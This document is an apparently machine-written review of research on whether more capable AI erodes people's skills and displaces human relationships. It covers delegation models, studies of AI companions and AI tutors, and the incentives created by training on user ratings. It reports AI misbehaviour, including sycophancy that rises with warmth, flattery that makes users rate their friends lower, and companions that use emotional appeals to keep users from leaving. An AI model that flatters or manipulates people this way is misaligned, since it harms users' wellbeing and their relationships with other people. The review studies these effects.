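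The Chinese rule harmed some people who were already attached to a companion. In response to it, Doubao and Qwen, the country's two largest AI apps, closed their custom characters on 15 July, the day it took effect, with about ten days' notice. Some users lost a companion they had talked to every day for two years and regarded as a lover, and others lost one modelled on a dead relative. A survey of these users before and after the closure could have shown how many were dependent and how many were, like the widow, managing well a month later.

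## The argument that better AI causes greater loss of skill

Many experiments on skill used AI systems that newer ones have since overtaken. Better systems might do less harm because they explain things more clearly, or more harm because people hand them more of the work. Few studies have tracked anyone's unaided skill while their AI improved, so the case for greater harm rests largely on an argument that several research groups have turned into mathematical models. It has four premises:

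1. People delegate more of a task as AI gets better at it.
2. Doing the task themselves maintains or builds their skill.
3. Disuse erodes it.
4. The less skilled people are, the more attractive delegation becomes.

The first three premises imply that people lose some skill each time AI improves. The fourth adds a feedback loop, because people who have lost some skill delegate more and so lose more. A small improvement in AI could then lead to a large loss of skill.

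### Evidence that people delegate more to better AI

Software development provides the most striking evidence for the first premise. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese news brief on the company's filing for a stock-market listing. Anthropic also says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). In a September post on the pace of AI development, the company said that this share had been under 1% in February.

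These figures don't show that engineers write less code by hand. According to the same brief, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If engineers wrote only 5% of that themselves, they would still be writing more than twice as much as in 2024 (0.05 × 45 = 2.25). Some of Claude's code may not have displaced human work at all, because nobody would otherwise have written it.

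The figures also fit poorly with the fourth premise, since Anthropic's engineers are presumably very skilled and still have Claude write most of the code. However, *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) supports that premise with data showing that less experienced developers accepted suggestions from the coding assistant GitHub Copilot more often.

People may also delegate more for reasons unrelated to quality. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), a large behavioural study, found that AI help can make tasks feel shorter than they are by reducing the effort involved. When Shaw and Nave's participants got no feedback, they stayed confident even as a chatbot gave them wrong answers. If people respond to ease more than to results, they might delegate heavily to a mediocre system, and improvements in quality would matter less than the argument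 implies.

The second and third premises have better support, at least for people who stop practising completely. But handing over part of a task does not always weaken the skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which using calculators improved students' mathematical skills. Those students were still taught mathematics, so the calculator may have changed what they practised more than how much they practised. Whether chatbots will have the same effect is an open question.

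### Huang and Vishnoi's model

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) expresses the feedback loop as two equations. The learner's skill, s, and the AI's skill, a, both run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible performance. The delegation level, p, is the share of tasks the learner hands over to the AI. The strength of decay, D, is how strongly disuse wears skill down compared with how strongly practice builds it.

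rate of change of s = s(1 − s) × [(1 − p)(1 − s) − D × p × s]

rate of change of p = k × p(1 − p) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

In the first equation, the term (1 − p)(1 − s) is the gain from practice, which grows with the share of tasks the learner does herself and with how much she has left to learn. The term D × p × s is the loss from disuse, which grows with the share she delegates and with how much skill she has to lose. The factor s(1 − s) slows all change when skill is near 0 or 1.

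The second equation measures the learner's errors and the AI's as squared distances from perfect performance. She delegates more when the AI's errors are smaller than hers, and less when they are larger. The constant k sets how quickly she adjusts.

If the learner never adjusts, and always delegates the same share p, only the first equation matters. Her skill settles where practice and disuse balance:

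s = (1 − p) / (1 − p + Dp)

With D = 2, someone who always delegates 30% of her tasks ends up with a skill of 0.54, and someone who always delegates 60% ends up with 0.25, regardless of their starting skill. More delegation leads to less skill, but nothing makes the decline accelerate.

When delegation responds to performance, there are two stable outcomes. In one, the learner reaches a skill of 1 and stops delegating. In the other, she delegates everything and her skill falls to 0. Which one she reaches depends on where she starts, and a boundary separates the starting points that lead to each. For a learner exactly as skilled as the AI, the boundary is at

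p = (1 − a) / (1 + (D − 1)a)

Mathematicians call this point a saddle. A learner exactly at this point would stay there, but almost any small change would move her towards one of the two outcomes.

Suppose a learner starts with a skill of 0.5 and delegates 30% of her tasks, with D = 2. If the AI's skill is also 0.5, the boundary is 0.5 / 1.5, or 33%, so she is just below it. Practice slightly outweighs disuse (0.35 against 0.30), so she overtakes the AI, delegates less, and keeps improving.

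If the same learner uses an AI with a skill of 0.9, the saddle is at 0.1 / 1.9, or 5.3%. That is the boundary for someone with a skill of 0.9. Huang and Vishnoi prove that the boundary is never higher for people with less skill, so for this learner it is at most 5.3%. Her skill still rises a little at first, but she delegates more because the AI makes far fewer errors than she does. Once she delegates about a third of her tasks, disuse outweighs practice and her skill begins to fall towards zero.

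The size of this effect depends heavily on D. The table gives the boundary for someone exactly as skilled as the AI.

| AI skill | Slow decay (D = 0.1) | Moderate decay (D = 1) | Fast decay (D = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91% | 50% | 33% |
| 0.7 | 81% | 30% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 53% | 10% | 5.3% |
| 0.99 | 9% | 1% | 0.5% |

Huang and Vishnoi use D = 2 in their graphs but did not estimate it from anyone's behaviour. Many skills that take weeks to learn take months to fade, which suggests a value below 1. Slower decay leaves more room for delegation, but that room shrinks in every column as the AI improves.

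The boundary would disappear if AI became better than any person could be. In the model, someone who keeps practising eventually performs perfectly and so overtakes any imperfect AI. If human skill instead stopped improving below the AI's level, everyone who delegated at all would end up delegating everything.

### Losing skill without losing much output

Huang and Vishnoi also prove that a learner who starts out less skilled than the AI can gain from it at first but eventually performs worse than if she had never used it. The learner with the better AI ends up with no skill of her own, but her work is as good as the AI's, at 0.9. It falls short only of the perfect performance that, in the model, everyone who keeps practising eventually reaches. As AI improves, learners become more likely to lose their skill, but the loss harms their work less as long as they still have the AI.

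The benefits of a better AI can also hide the loss of skill for longer. The AI's advantage lasts at most until the learner would have caught up with it by practising alone. Starting from a skill of 0.5, she would need about 0.9 of the model's time units to reach 0.6, about 10 to reach 0.9 and about 103 to reach 0.99. An employer who compared the output of workers with and without a very good AI might therefore see only gains for years.

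### The enrichment paradox

Park and colleagues built a similar model and named it after a paradox in ecology, in which a richer food supply can destabilise populations of predators and prey. They added social pressure, so that people delegate more when others do, and assumed that a skill is very hard to regain once it is almost gone.

Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people whose AI could do 70% of their tasks. Average human skill stayed above 0.80 when AI capability was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at a capability of 0.85 and to 0.16 at 0.90. They put the critical threshold near 0.85, where skill falls most steeply.

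The number comes from the simulation and cannot be derived from the equations alone. In the equations, people who keep their full skill and delegate nothing remain stable until AI capability reaches 1, but in the simulation, random events push some people across the boundary sooner. The threshold ranged from about 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the settings.

To connect the model to real skills, Park and colleagues estimated how fast people forget from four studies.

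| Skill | Result they used | How they read it | Forgetting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 17% lower scores after four sessions with GPT-4 | A 17% decline | 4.7% per session |
| Finding growths in colonoscopies | 21% lower detection rate | A 21% decline in 12 weeks | 2% per week |
| Spatial memory | A correlation of −0.68 with GPS use | A 30% decline in three years | 1% per month |
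| Flying | 38% of pilots failed a task | A 38% decline in 20 years | 0.2% per month |

Each rate is estimated from a single data point. A curve with one adjustable rate can pass through any single point, so these fits are not evidence for a threshold or the feedback loop. Park and colleagues acknowledge this.

A failure rate also doesn't measure how much ability people have lost. Suppose the pass mark is 70 and most pilots used to score about 72. If each pilot's score dropped four points, most would now fail, even though their scores had fallen by only about 6%. A correlation doesn't measure how far anyone's memory declined either. The 17% gap among students reflects never-skilling, or failing to learn a skill in the first place, rather than forgetting. The doctors' lower detection rate may reflect their heavier workload.

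Park and colleagues' largest test uses 102 national results from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds, covering 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model fits these results closely (R² = 0.946, where 1 is a perfect fit). But the test uses internet adoption as a proxy for delegation, and a teenager with internet access has not necessarily delegated any mathematics. The data also end before chatbots were in common use. Much else changed in schools over that period, and Park and colleagues accept that the data can't establish a cause.

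Park and colleagues also measured how close real AI systems were to the threshold by dividing the systems' scores on four professional tests by those of human experts. On this measure, GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023. If the threshold were real and these tests measured the right thing, AI would have crossed it more than three years ago. The evidence on skill since then is mixed and doesn't look like a collapse, although slow forgetting could delay one. Park and colleagues call the threshold "a model-derived hypothesis rather than an established empirical fact".

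The benefits of the simulated remedies are also smaller than they first appear. With AI capability at 0.90, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI preserved 92% more skill, but this raised average skill only from 0.16 to 0.31, which is still a severe loss.

### How more help can reduce output

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) examines whether better AI can make people less productive even while they still have access to it. In the paper's model, people choose how hard to work. Skill, effort and AI help all contribute to output, and effort also builds skill, which otherwise decays. More AI help leads people to put in less effort, so fewer become skilled.

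An invented example shows how this can reduce average output. Suppose people are either unskilled or skilled, and skill is worth three units of input. Output equals input up to one unit, and each further unit of input adds half a unit of output. People make just enough effort to reach one unit of input. Unskilled people become skilled at a rate of 0.05 plus their effort, and skilled people lose their skill at a rate of 1.

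| AI help | Effort by the unskilled | Share who are skilled | Output, unskilled | Output, skilled | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 51% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 35% | 1.00 | 2.25 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 1.00 | 2.50 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 0 | 5% | 1.50 | 3.00 | 1.57 |

More help never reduces the output of a skilled or an unskilled person. Average output still falls when help rises from zero to one unit, because far fewer people are skilled. Once unskilled people have stopped making any effort, further help can't discourage them, so average output recovers. In this example, average output is lower with mediocre AI than with no AI or very good AI.

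The fall in average output depends on people losing skill quickly. If they lost it at a rate of 0.01 instead of 1, average output would rise from 1.99 without help to 2.25 with one unit of help. Aouad and colleagues therefore expect the problem to affect newly learned, advanced skills more than basic ones that people rarely forget.

They also describe how output can fall without any loss of skill. Suppose an AI works nine times in ten, and people must decide how much of a task to do before they know whether it has worked. Without AI, they do the whole task. If the AI can do half, they do the other half, and on average 95% of the work gets done. If it can do everything, they do nothing, and the average falls to 90%. Output does not fall if people can recognise a failure and step in.

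Recognising AI failures takes skill, and this could divide people into two groups. Skilled workers notice when the AI fails and do the work themselves, which keeps them in practice. Less skilled workers don't notice, so they miss the practice that would have taught them to recognise failures. Aouad and colleagues show that under some conditions the population splits into a low-skill and a high-skill group with few people in between. This resembles Huang and Vishnoi's two outcomes, although here the skilled group keeps using AI.

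### Learning from AI and relearning without it

Huang and Vishnoi's main model assumes that people learn nothing from work they delegate. The Middlebury students, who learned more with AI than without it, are a counterexample. When Huang and Vishnoi let people learn from the AI's output, the low-skill outcome remains, but skill no longer falls to zero. If the effect of this learning is as strong as the decay, skill settles at half the AI's level. The learner who started at 0.5 and used an AI with a skill of 0.9 would then end at 0.45, not far below where she began. Better AI would raise the level at which skill settles, which counts against the claim that it causes greater losses.

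The models also differ on whether people can recover. In Huang and Vishnoi's equations, someone whose skill s is near zero improves very slowly even if she practises all the time, because the factor s(1 − s) is close to zero. Park and colleagues make a similar assumption and conclude that a society might need centuries to recover a skill. Yet people often relearn a skill faster than they first learned it.

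*The Capability Transfer* (2026) uses equations by Caosun and Aral that imply the opposite. In these equations, a person's skill moves towards a level set by how much they use AI, and it moves faster the further it is from that level. So if the AI disappears, the people who have lost the most skill improve fastest. Two of the argument's premises, that practice builds skill and disuse erodes it, are therefore compatible with either a near-permanent loss or a quick recovery. The outcome depends on the shape of the learning curve, and Huang and Vishnoi say they did not choose theirs as an empirical claim about how people learn.

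### People who value learning or plan ahead

So far, the people in these models have cared only about immediate results. Huang and Vishnoi also consider a learner who counts lost practice as a penalty each time she delegates. With a skill of 0.5, her squared error is 0.25, compared with 0.01 for an AI with a skill of 0.9. If she sets the penalty at 0.24, the AI's advantage disappears. She then delegates as though the AI's skill were 0.5, and she keeps her own skill.

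That is a high value to place on practice, equal to everything she would gain from the AI's better work. But the value required hardly rises as the AI improves further, because even a perfect AI would have an advantage of only 0.25. Someone who values practice this much could keep practicing despite almost any improvement in the quality of the AI's work, though she might still switch to an AI that saved her more time.

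When Aouad and colleagues extended their model to fully rational people who consider the future, they found that better AI can still reduce unskilled people's output. These people work harder than short-sighted ones would, but because effort is a burden, they may accept producing less later in return for an easier time now.

The person deciding how much to use AI may also not be the one who risks losing skill. *The Capability Transfer* assigns a discount rate of 0.33 to a manager with a three-year horizon and 0.10 to a worker. A higher rate gives less weight to the future, so the manager would accept a greater loss of the worker's skill for the same immediate gain.

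*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) describes a firm that can preserve skill by keeping workers involved in tasks that the AI could do alone. This slows production now but leaves the firm with people who can take over when the AI fails. As the AI becomes more reliable, the firm needs those people less often, and they get less practice from its failures. A firm that plans well might therefore judge the loss of skill worthwhile and allow it, so planning prevents only unintended losses.

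### Data that would test the models

A good test would measure delegation and unaided skill repeatedly in the same people. In *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, Di Santi and Florida (2026) propose regular tests with the AI switched off. They define a drift rate as the change in unaided score divided by the time between tests. Someone who falls from 70 to 64 marks in six months has a drift rate of −1 mark a month. Huang and Vishnoi add that researchers should choose the unaided tasks at random. Otherwise, a learner who does only the easy tasks herself would look more skilled than she is.

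Researchers could randomly assign several hundred beginners in a subject such as programming to a weaker AI, a stronger AI or no AI, and let those with AI delegate as much as they liked for a year. This would test the first premise, that people delegate more to better AI, because the two AI groups would differ only in how good their AI was. If people with the stronger AI didn't delegate more, the argument would fail.

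Lower average skill in the stronger-AI group would support the first three premises but not the feedback loop, since it could result from a steady loss with no acceleration. If the loop exists, people who start with similar skill and delegation but on opposite sides of the boundary should diverge, and small early changes should have lasting effects. Researchers could test both predictions by making half of each AI group wait a month for access. According to Huang and Vishnoi, their model would be seriously challenged if early reliance had no effect on later skill among people who began equally skilled, or if better AI did not lower the boundary.

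Testing the enrichment paradox would require more than two levels of AI. With five or six, researchers could see whether unaided skill falls gradually as AI improves or drops sharply between two neighbouring levels. At the end of the year, they could take the AI away from everyone and offer lessons to those who had lost the most. Park and colleagues' model implies that people with almost no skill left would barely improve, while Caosun and Aral's equations imply that they would improve fastest.

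## The argument that better companions will displace people more

The learners in Huang and Vishnoi's model hand over more work as AI gets better at it. People might treat company in the same way and turn to a chatbot more often as it becomes a better listener. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, traces this reasoning in the statements of five speakers. They expect AI to offer attention and empathy without human limitations, some people to prefer it, and relationships between people to suffer. The argument has three premises:

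1. AI is getting better at giving people what they look for in company.
2. People move towards whichever company rewards them more.
3. Human relationships do not gain enough from AI companions to offset this move.

The purest form of the argument applies even if companions have no faults. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) suggests that AI may eventually offer healthier relationships than people can, which could make human relationships seem inferior or needlessly burdensome.

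### Is AI becoming better company?

Kirk and colleagues also measured how warm AI models have become. They gave 100 prompts to 100 models released from 2023 to 2025. GPT-4.1 scored each reply from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking behaviour, the kind of warmth they had varied in their chatbot trials. Scores rose by an average of 0.95 points a year (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21).

A friendlier manner does not necessarily make a model better company. People in the trials liked moderate warmth best, so if models kept getting warmer, they would eventually become too warm for most users. The chatbot was also more sycophantic when it was warmer. When Kirk and colleagues pushed it slightly beyond the range used in the trials, it scored 37% on tests of sycophancy at the cold end and 89% at the warm end.

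Blind comparisons are better evidence for the first premise. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) had 641 people rate advice to a friend facing a break-up. People rated GPT-4's advice higher than human advice (4.02 against 3.58 out of 5), regardless of who was labelled as the author. They thought GPT-4's texts showed more understanding and willingness to help, but no more sharing of the friend's feelings.

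AI can also create a sense of closeness. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had students exchange answers to increasingly personal questions with a partner they believed was another student. Students whose partner was an AI felt closer to their partner than those with a human partner did (4.48 against 3.85 on a nine-point scale). The AI answered as invented students, who revealed more about themselves than the human partners did, which may explain the difference. When the questions were small talk, students felt closer to the human partners, though that difference could be due to chance.

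These tests favor AI. Kleinert and colleagues collected all the partners' answers in advance, so the human partners could not respond to anything a student wrote. Still, AI's advantage appears in many studies. *Empathy on Demand* (2026), a study concerning verbal harassment, found that people felt more heard after replies from AI than from human experts (effect size 0.82).

The evidence therefore supports the first premise well for short, written sympathy. But Kleinert and colleagues generated their AI answers in February 2024, with a model that is now long out of date. If AI could draw people away from one another just by writing more sympathetic messages than a stranger, it could have started doing so years ago, so much of the argument depends on the second premise.

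### Do people choose the more rewarding company?

In Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht's *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026), participants imagined painful situations, such as a father's sudden death, and chose each time whether to read a reply from a person or an AI. In the first experiment they rated the AI's replies 0.89 points higher on a seven-point scale, yet chose the human 57% of the time.

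The next two experiments suggest that the quality of replies has only a modest influence on whether people choose a human or an AI. In the second, students rated the AI's replies about 0.8 points higher but chose the human 58% of the time. The third used better human replies, some of them by trained crisis responders, which cut the AI's lead to about 0.2 points but raised the human share only to 62%. The comparison is rough because the situations also differed between the two experiments, but it gives little reason to expect that a slightly better AI would attract many more people.

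One reason for this reluctance is that support seems worse when people think it comes from a machine. In *Attitudes towards AI counseling*, everyone talked to the same chatbot. People who were told it was human rated its support 7.12 on average, and those who knew it was an AI rated it 6.34, about half a standard deviation lower. In an experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, people described a difficult situation and received a reply from an AI or a person. The AI's replies made people feel more heard, but that advantage disappeared when people believed an AI had written them. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that the two kinds of reply did equally well when labeled accurately.

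Festor and colleagues found only a small penalty, which was not statistically significant by the strict standard they had set. Their participants were judging advice meant for someone else, and people may care more about who is speaking when the sympathy is for them.

### Does familiarity remove the penalty?

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or with another participant, then randomly assigned them one or the other for a five-minute conversation. People rated the AI as more empathetic than a human partner only if they had said they preferred the AI, although its replies were equally empathetic to those who had preferred a human.

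Before the conversation, 70% of participants in one experiment and 63% in the other chose the AI. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Shi and colleagues conclude that using AI for support makes people more willing to choose it again, but talking to the AI seems to have left its overall popularity about the same, while talking to a person reduced it sharply. This before-and-after comparison is approximate because some participants were excluded between the two questions.

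Participants who talked to a person found them much less judgemental than expected (effect size 1.02). Fear of judgement was one of the main predictors of choosing the AI. Someone who always confides in a chatbot may therefore never discover that this fear was exaggerated, and could keep choosing the chatbot even if chatbots didn't improve.

Preferences did shift over a longer period. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports further results from Fang and colleagues' four-week trial of GPT-4o. Among participants assigned to discuss personal topics, the share who said they would talk to a human about personal issues fell by 10.3 percentage points, and the share who said they would talk to an AI rose by 11.6. Among those assigned impersonal topics, neither share changed much. But these are stated preferences, and the trial found no significant effect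 of the assigned topic on loneliness or time spent with people.

Familiarity could also make AI less appealing. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) found in six studies that support from AI works partly because people fear its judgement less, and partly because it shows more empathy than they expected. The first advantage may last, but the second should fade as people come to expect that empathy.

### Memory, voice and other improvements

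Not every improvement to an AI companion brings people closer to it. In Kirk and colleagues' trials, participants clearly noticed when the chatbot remembered them, but memory did not make it more likeable or engaging. Memory shifted their view of the chatbot from tool toward friend by only 3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 14 points for warmth.

*Tailored to you*, a study from Google DeepMind, compared the effect of a chatbot's memory of past conversations with that of other information about the user. For five days, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another's had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third's had no information about the user. People in all three groups grew closer to the chatbot each day, and equally so, which means that returning to it mattered more than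 the information it had about them.

The groups did differ in how they felt about asking people for advice. Participants whose chatbot had a memory, or no information about them, became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts, while those whose chatbot had a profile of them did not. The researchers suggest that a chatbot working from a profile seems more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a friend. This is a guess, and the profile group's difference from the group without personalisation was clearly significant only for experts. If the guess is right, some kinds of personalisation could make a companion more useful without making it more likely to displace people.

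Adapting to the user can make a companion less satisfying. Brandt and Wang (2025), in *The Adaptation Paradox*, had 162 people chat for ten minutes with a companion that either kept a fixed style or quietly matched theirs. People were less satisfied with the matching companion (effect size 0.35) and thought it less adaptive, perhaps because its personality seemed unstable. Letting people design a picture of the companion increased their rapport with it.

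Voice made no significant difference in the revised analysis of Fang and colleagues' trial. The evidence on physical presence is weaker, because *If I Can See You* (2026) reports only what interviewees expected from companions with virtual bodies. Some thought they would want to see other people less, and others thought they could practise empathy or become more patient. A robot that can hug someone or help them out of a chair might have quite different effects.

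### The comparison with junk food

In biology, a supernormal stimulus is an exaggerated version of something an animal evolved to respond to. Some birds, for example, will try to sit on a huge artificial egg instead of their own. People often describe junk food as the human equivalent, because it has more sugar, salt and fat than the foods that shaped our appetites. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* makes a similar argument about AI companions. It lists seven features that strengthen attachment and argues that companions have all of them, whereas people are not always available and do judge one another. But the comparison depends on which features are listed, since a list that included being able to hold someone's hand would favour people.

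The comparison fits some of the evidence. Kirk and colleagues found that warm chatbots increased people's wish for AI companionship without improving their psychosocial health, much as a snack can create an appetite without providing much nourishment. But while the bird responds more strongly to bigger eggs, people did not keep responding more strongly as warmth increased. Junk food is a better comparison on this point, since a drink can be too sweet.

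The more serious problem with the junk food analogy is that crisps taste much the same to someone who has read the ingredients, whereas sympathy often loses some of its value when people learn that a machine wrote it. A companion's appeal therefore depends on what its user believes as well as on what it says. Another difference is that junk food replaces meals because people can only eat so much, but time with a chatbot need not come out of time with friends.

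### What human relationships gain or lose

Companions could make up for some of the time they take by helping users get on better with people, as practice with Noora did. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for such benefits in their three-week study and found none from flattery. People felt increasingly understood by the flattering chatbot, but no better understood by other people. Users of a neutral chatbot rated people an average of 0.56 points higher than the chatbot at understanding them. Among users of the flattering chatbot, the gap was 0.13 points, and this narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the fall in these users' satisfaction with their social lives. They may have been judging their friends against the chatbot.

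People who have never used AI can lose social contact too because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a companion takes up a user's social attention without another person taking part. If a woman tells her troubles to a chatbot instead of her sister, the sister also misses the conversation. She may then call less often, which would make the chatbot look better by comparison. One young woman whom Chen and Hiniker interviewed felt that constant validation from her AI companion had left her less able to comfort others, so her friends may also have been getting less comfort from her.

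The sister might instead be relieved. If the calls had become exhausting, shorter, happier ones could improve the relationship. Trials that measure only chatbot users will not detect either outcome, so the third premise remains largely untested.

### Being needed, chosen and known

One objection to the whole argument is that people want things from each other that no improvement in a chatbot's behaviour can supply. A friend who spends an evening listening has chosen to be there, but an AI companion's attention is not a choice in the same sense because it has nowhere else to be. The psychologist Anat Perry adds, in Nautilus' *Your Chatbot Friend Is Only Pretending to Like You*, that a chatbot cannot share someone's joy or pain because that comes from real-life experience.

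People do act as though this matters. Neuroscience News' *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing* reports that participants in research by Perry and colleagues were willing to wait days or weeks for a person's reply rather than get a chatbot's immediately. The findings on memory also fit the objection. If being known matters because of who knows us, a chatbot that recalls yesterday's conversation will not necessarily feel closer.

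An AI companion can imitate needing its user by claiming to be lonely or upset. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* predicts that some users will give companions care they would otherwise have given to people. The paper suggests that adolescents, and older people who have lost relatives or pets, may be especially vulnerable.

The objection is also weaker if users come to believe that their companion has a life of its own. Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate whether AI is really conscious and has feelings. After a month, those who had talked to warm chatbots gave ratings about 5 points higher out of 100 than those who had talked to cold ones. A single conversation had no such effect. Most participants still doubted that AI is conscious, but a companion could gain some of a person's appeal by changing what people believe about it.

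### Capability or commercial aim

A developer can make a companion more attractive without making it more capable. Kirk and colleagues adjusted one model's warmth, which changed how attached people became to it. The model's scores on most tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming stayed within 2% to 5% of normal. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise changed only how a chatbot responded to people's views.

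Companies that earn more when users stay longer have a reason to make such changes. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that tried to intensify the relationship. One woman's relationship became romantic after the AI wrote an essay about something they had been discussing. Another woman planned to delete the app after her exam, but the companion's farewell made her "second-guess everything".

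Companies can also make their models warmer without intending to. They usually train models on people's ratings of single conversations, and people give those ratings before the appeal of warmth has begun to fade.

Commercial design explains only part of this shift. In Fang and colleagues' trial, participants' preferences shifted towards AI after conversations with ordinary ChatGPT, which had not been instructed to provide emotional support. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi and colleagues argue that people often drift into confiding in a chatbot, for example by asking for help with a tense email and then complaining about the coworker involved. People will have more of these conversations with a model that is better at email, even if its developer does not want them to.

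To separate the effect of a model's capability from the effect of its aim, researchers could give people either a weaker or a stronger model, and set each model up either to prolong conversations or to encourage contact with other people. If capability displaces people, users of the stronger model should see others less under both aims. If the aim matters more, they should see others less than users of the weaker model do when the aim is to prolong conversations, and more when it is to encourage contact. The second result seems more likely, because it takes skill to judge when to suggest calling a friend, and which friend.

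Shi and colleagues want chatbots to make such suggestions and developers to stop rewarding engagement in emotional conversations. AI may also help people write more supportive messages to each other, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. But Perry and colleagues found that people valued a person's sympathy less when they suspected that AI had helped write it.

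## The argument that better AI will protect human capacities or make them unnecessary

More capable AI could protect people's abilities because it would be better at judging when to help and when to hold back. An AI that can judge when to suggest calling a friend might also judge when a student needs a hint instead of an answer. A separate argument is that losing a skill does no harm once a machine reliably does the work. The two arguments lead to different policies, because if losing an obsolete skill does no harm, there is little point in building AI to teach it.

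### AI tutors

Some AI tutors leave pupils better at working alone. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Pupils tutored with LearnLM's help went on to solve 66.2% of new problems on later mathematics topics, while pupils who had only human tutors solved 60.7%. People also took part in the LearnLM sessions, so the trial doesn't show how pupils would do with the AI alone.

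*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports small randomised trials of Medly, an AI tutor, among pupils preparing for science GCSEs, the exams pupils in England take at about 16. Pupils who used Medly wrote better extended answers shortly afterwards than those who revised as usual. Medly paid for the evaluation and some pupils dropped out, so the evaluators call for replication.

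Experienced workers may also learn from AI. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 experiment by Autor and colleagues in which using an AI drafting assistant helped senior patent lawyers, but not junior ones, do better work later without it. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to see what was good about the AI's drafts.

These results show that AI can strengthen a skill, but not that it will do so more often as it improves. Contractor and Reyes explain why with a simple model of a student writing an essay. An AI that explains well makes each hour of her reading more productive, but if it also writes well, it removes her reason to write, and she hands over the essay once the AI's version is good enough compared with her own. The more she values knowledge, the better the AI's essay has to be before she does this. A more capable AI is likely to be better at both, so the net effect depends on the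 student and on how the developer has set up the AI.

Researchers could test how a model's capability affects learning by giving a weaker and a stronger model the same teaching instructions, having each tutor students, and then testing the students without AI. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* recommends repeating small trials as the technology changes, which would show whether newer AI tutors teach better.

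### A chatbot that encourages human contact

The equivalent for companionship would be a chatbot that sends its users back to other people. One such design is the well-being app Flourish, which *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested in the six-week study where students came to feel more connected to their university. The app's chatbot, Sunnie, talks with users about their mood and suggests activities, such as paying someone a compliment or having a meaningful conversation.

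The trial randomly assigned 486 students at three US institutions to use the app at least twice a week or to join a waiting list. Loneliness fell in both groups over the term, but faster among students with the app, who also gained a stronger sense of belonging. By week six they reported more positive moods (effect size 0.33). Depression, anxiety and stress did not change measurably.

The evidence is fairly weak. For most of the benefits, a difference at least as large would arise by chance 2% to 5% of the time if the app did nothing, and the researchers measured many outcomes. Students on the waiting list had no alternative activity, so some of the benefit may have come from expecting the app to help. Two of the researchers work for the company, and a third, De Freitas, advises it and owns shares in it. He also led the study in which Flourish, unlike five other apps, made no emotional appeals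 when users said goodbye.

Cachia and colleagues suspect that Sunnie's suggestions to contact other people helped. A new trial could test this by giving half the students a version of the app without those suggestions. It should also count the hours students spend with others and continue after they lose access, because the original trial measured only feelings, and only while students had the app.

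### Why training on approval works against restraint

Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of individual replies. A student stuck on her homework will probably rate a full solution above a hint, because the solution lets her finish. The benefit of the hint appears in an exam weeks later, too late to affect her rating. Training on those ratings therefore favours the solution. A more capable model would only get better at producing whatever earns high ratings, so it would not correct this.

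Immediate results can differ greatly from later ones. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* reports that the ordinary chatbot in Bastani and colleagues' experiment raised students' practice scores by 48%, but their later unaided exam scores fell by 17%. Sharma and colleagues found that people also tend to approve of personal conversations that could disempower them.

Asking people later might produce better ratings. At the end of the Middlebury trial, students who had worked without AI guessed that it would have raised their test scores by 25.5 percentage points, while those who had been allowed to use it guessed 3.0 points. In the October 2026 version of Contractor and Reyes' paper, the actual gain a week after the study session was 3.9 points, just short of statistical significance. Students who had used AI and then taken a test without it were thus much more realistic on average.

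A developer could go further and reward a model when its users later do well without its help. A mathematics platform already has the test scores to do this. But each result would take weeks to arrive, and it would be hard to tell which of a hundred replies had helped. For a companion chatbot, the developer would have to find out how users' friendships were going, which many people would consider intrusive.

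### What developers promise

OpenAI has publicly rejected the crudest version of this incentive. The Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states that the company intends to optimise replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time spent on its products that doesn't benefit them.

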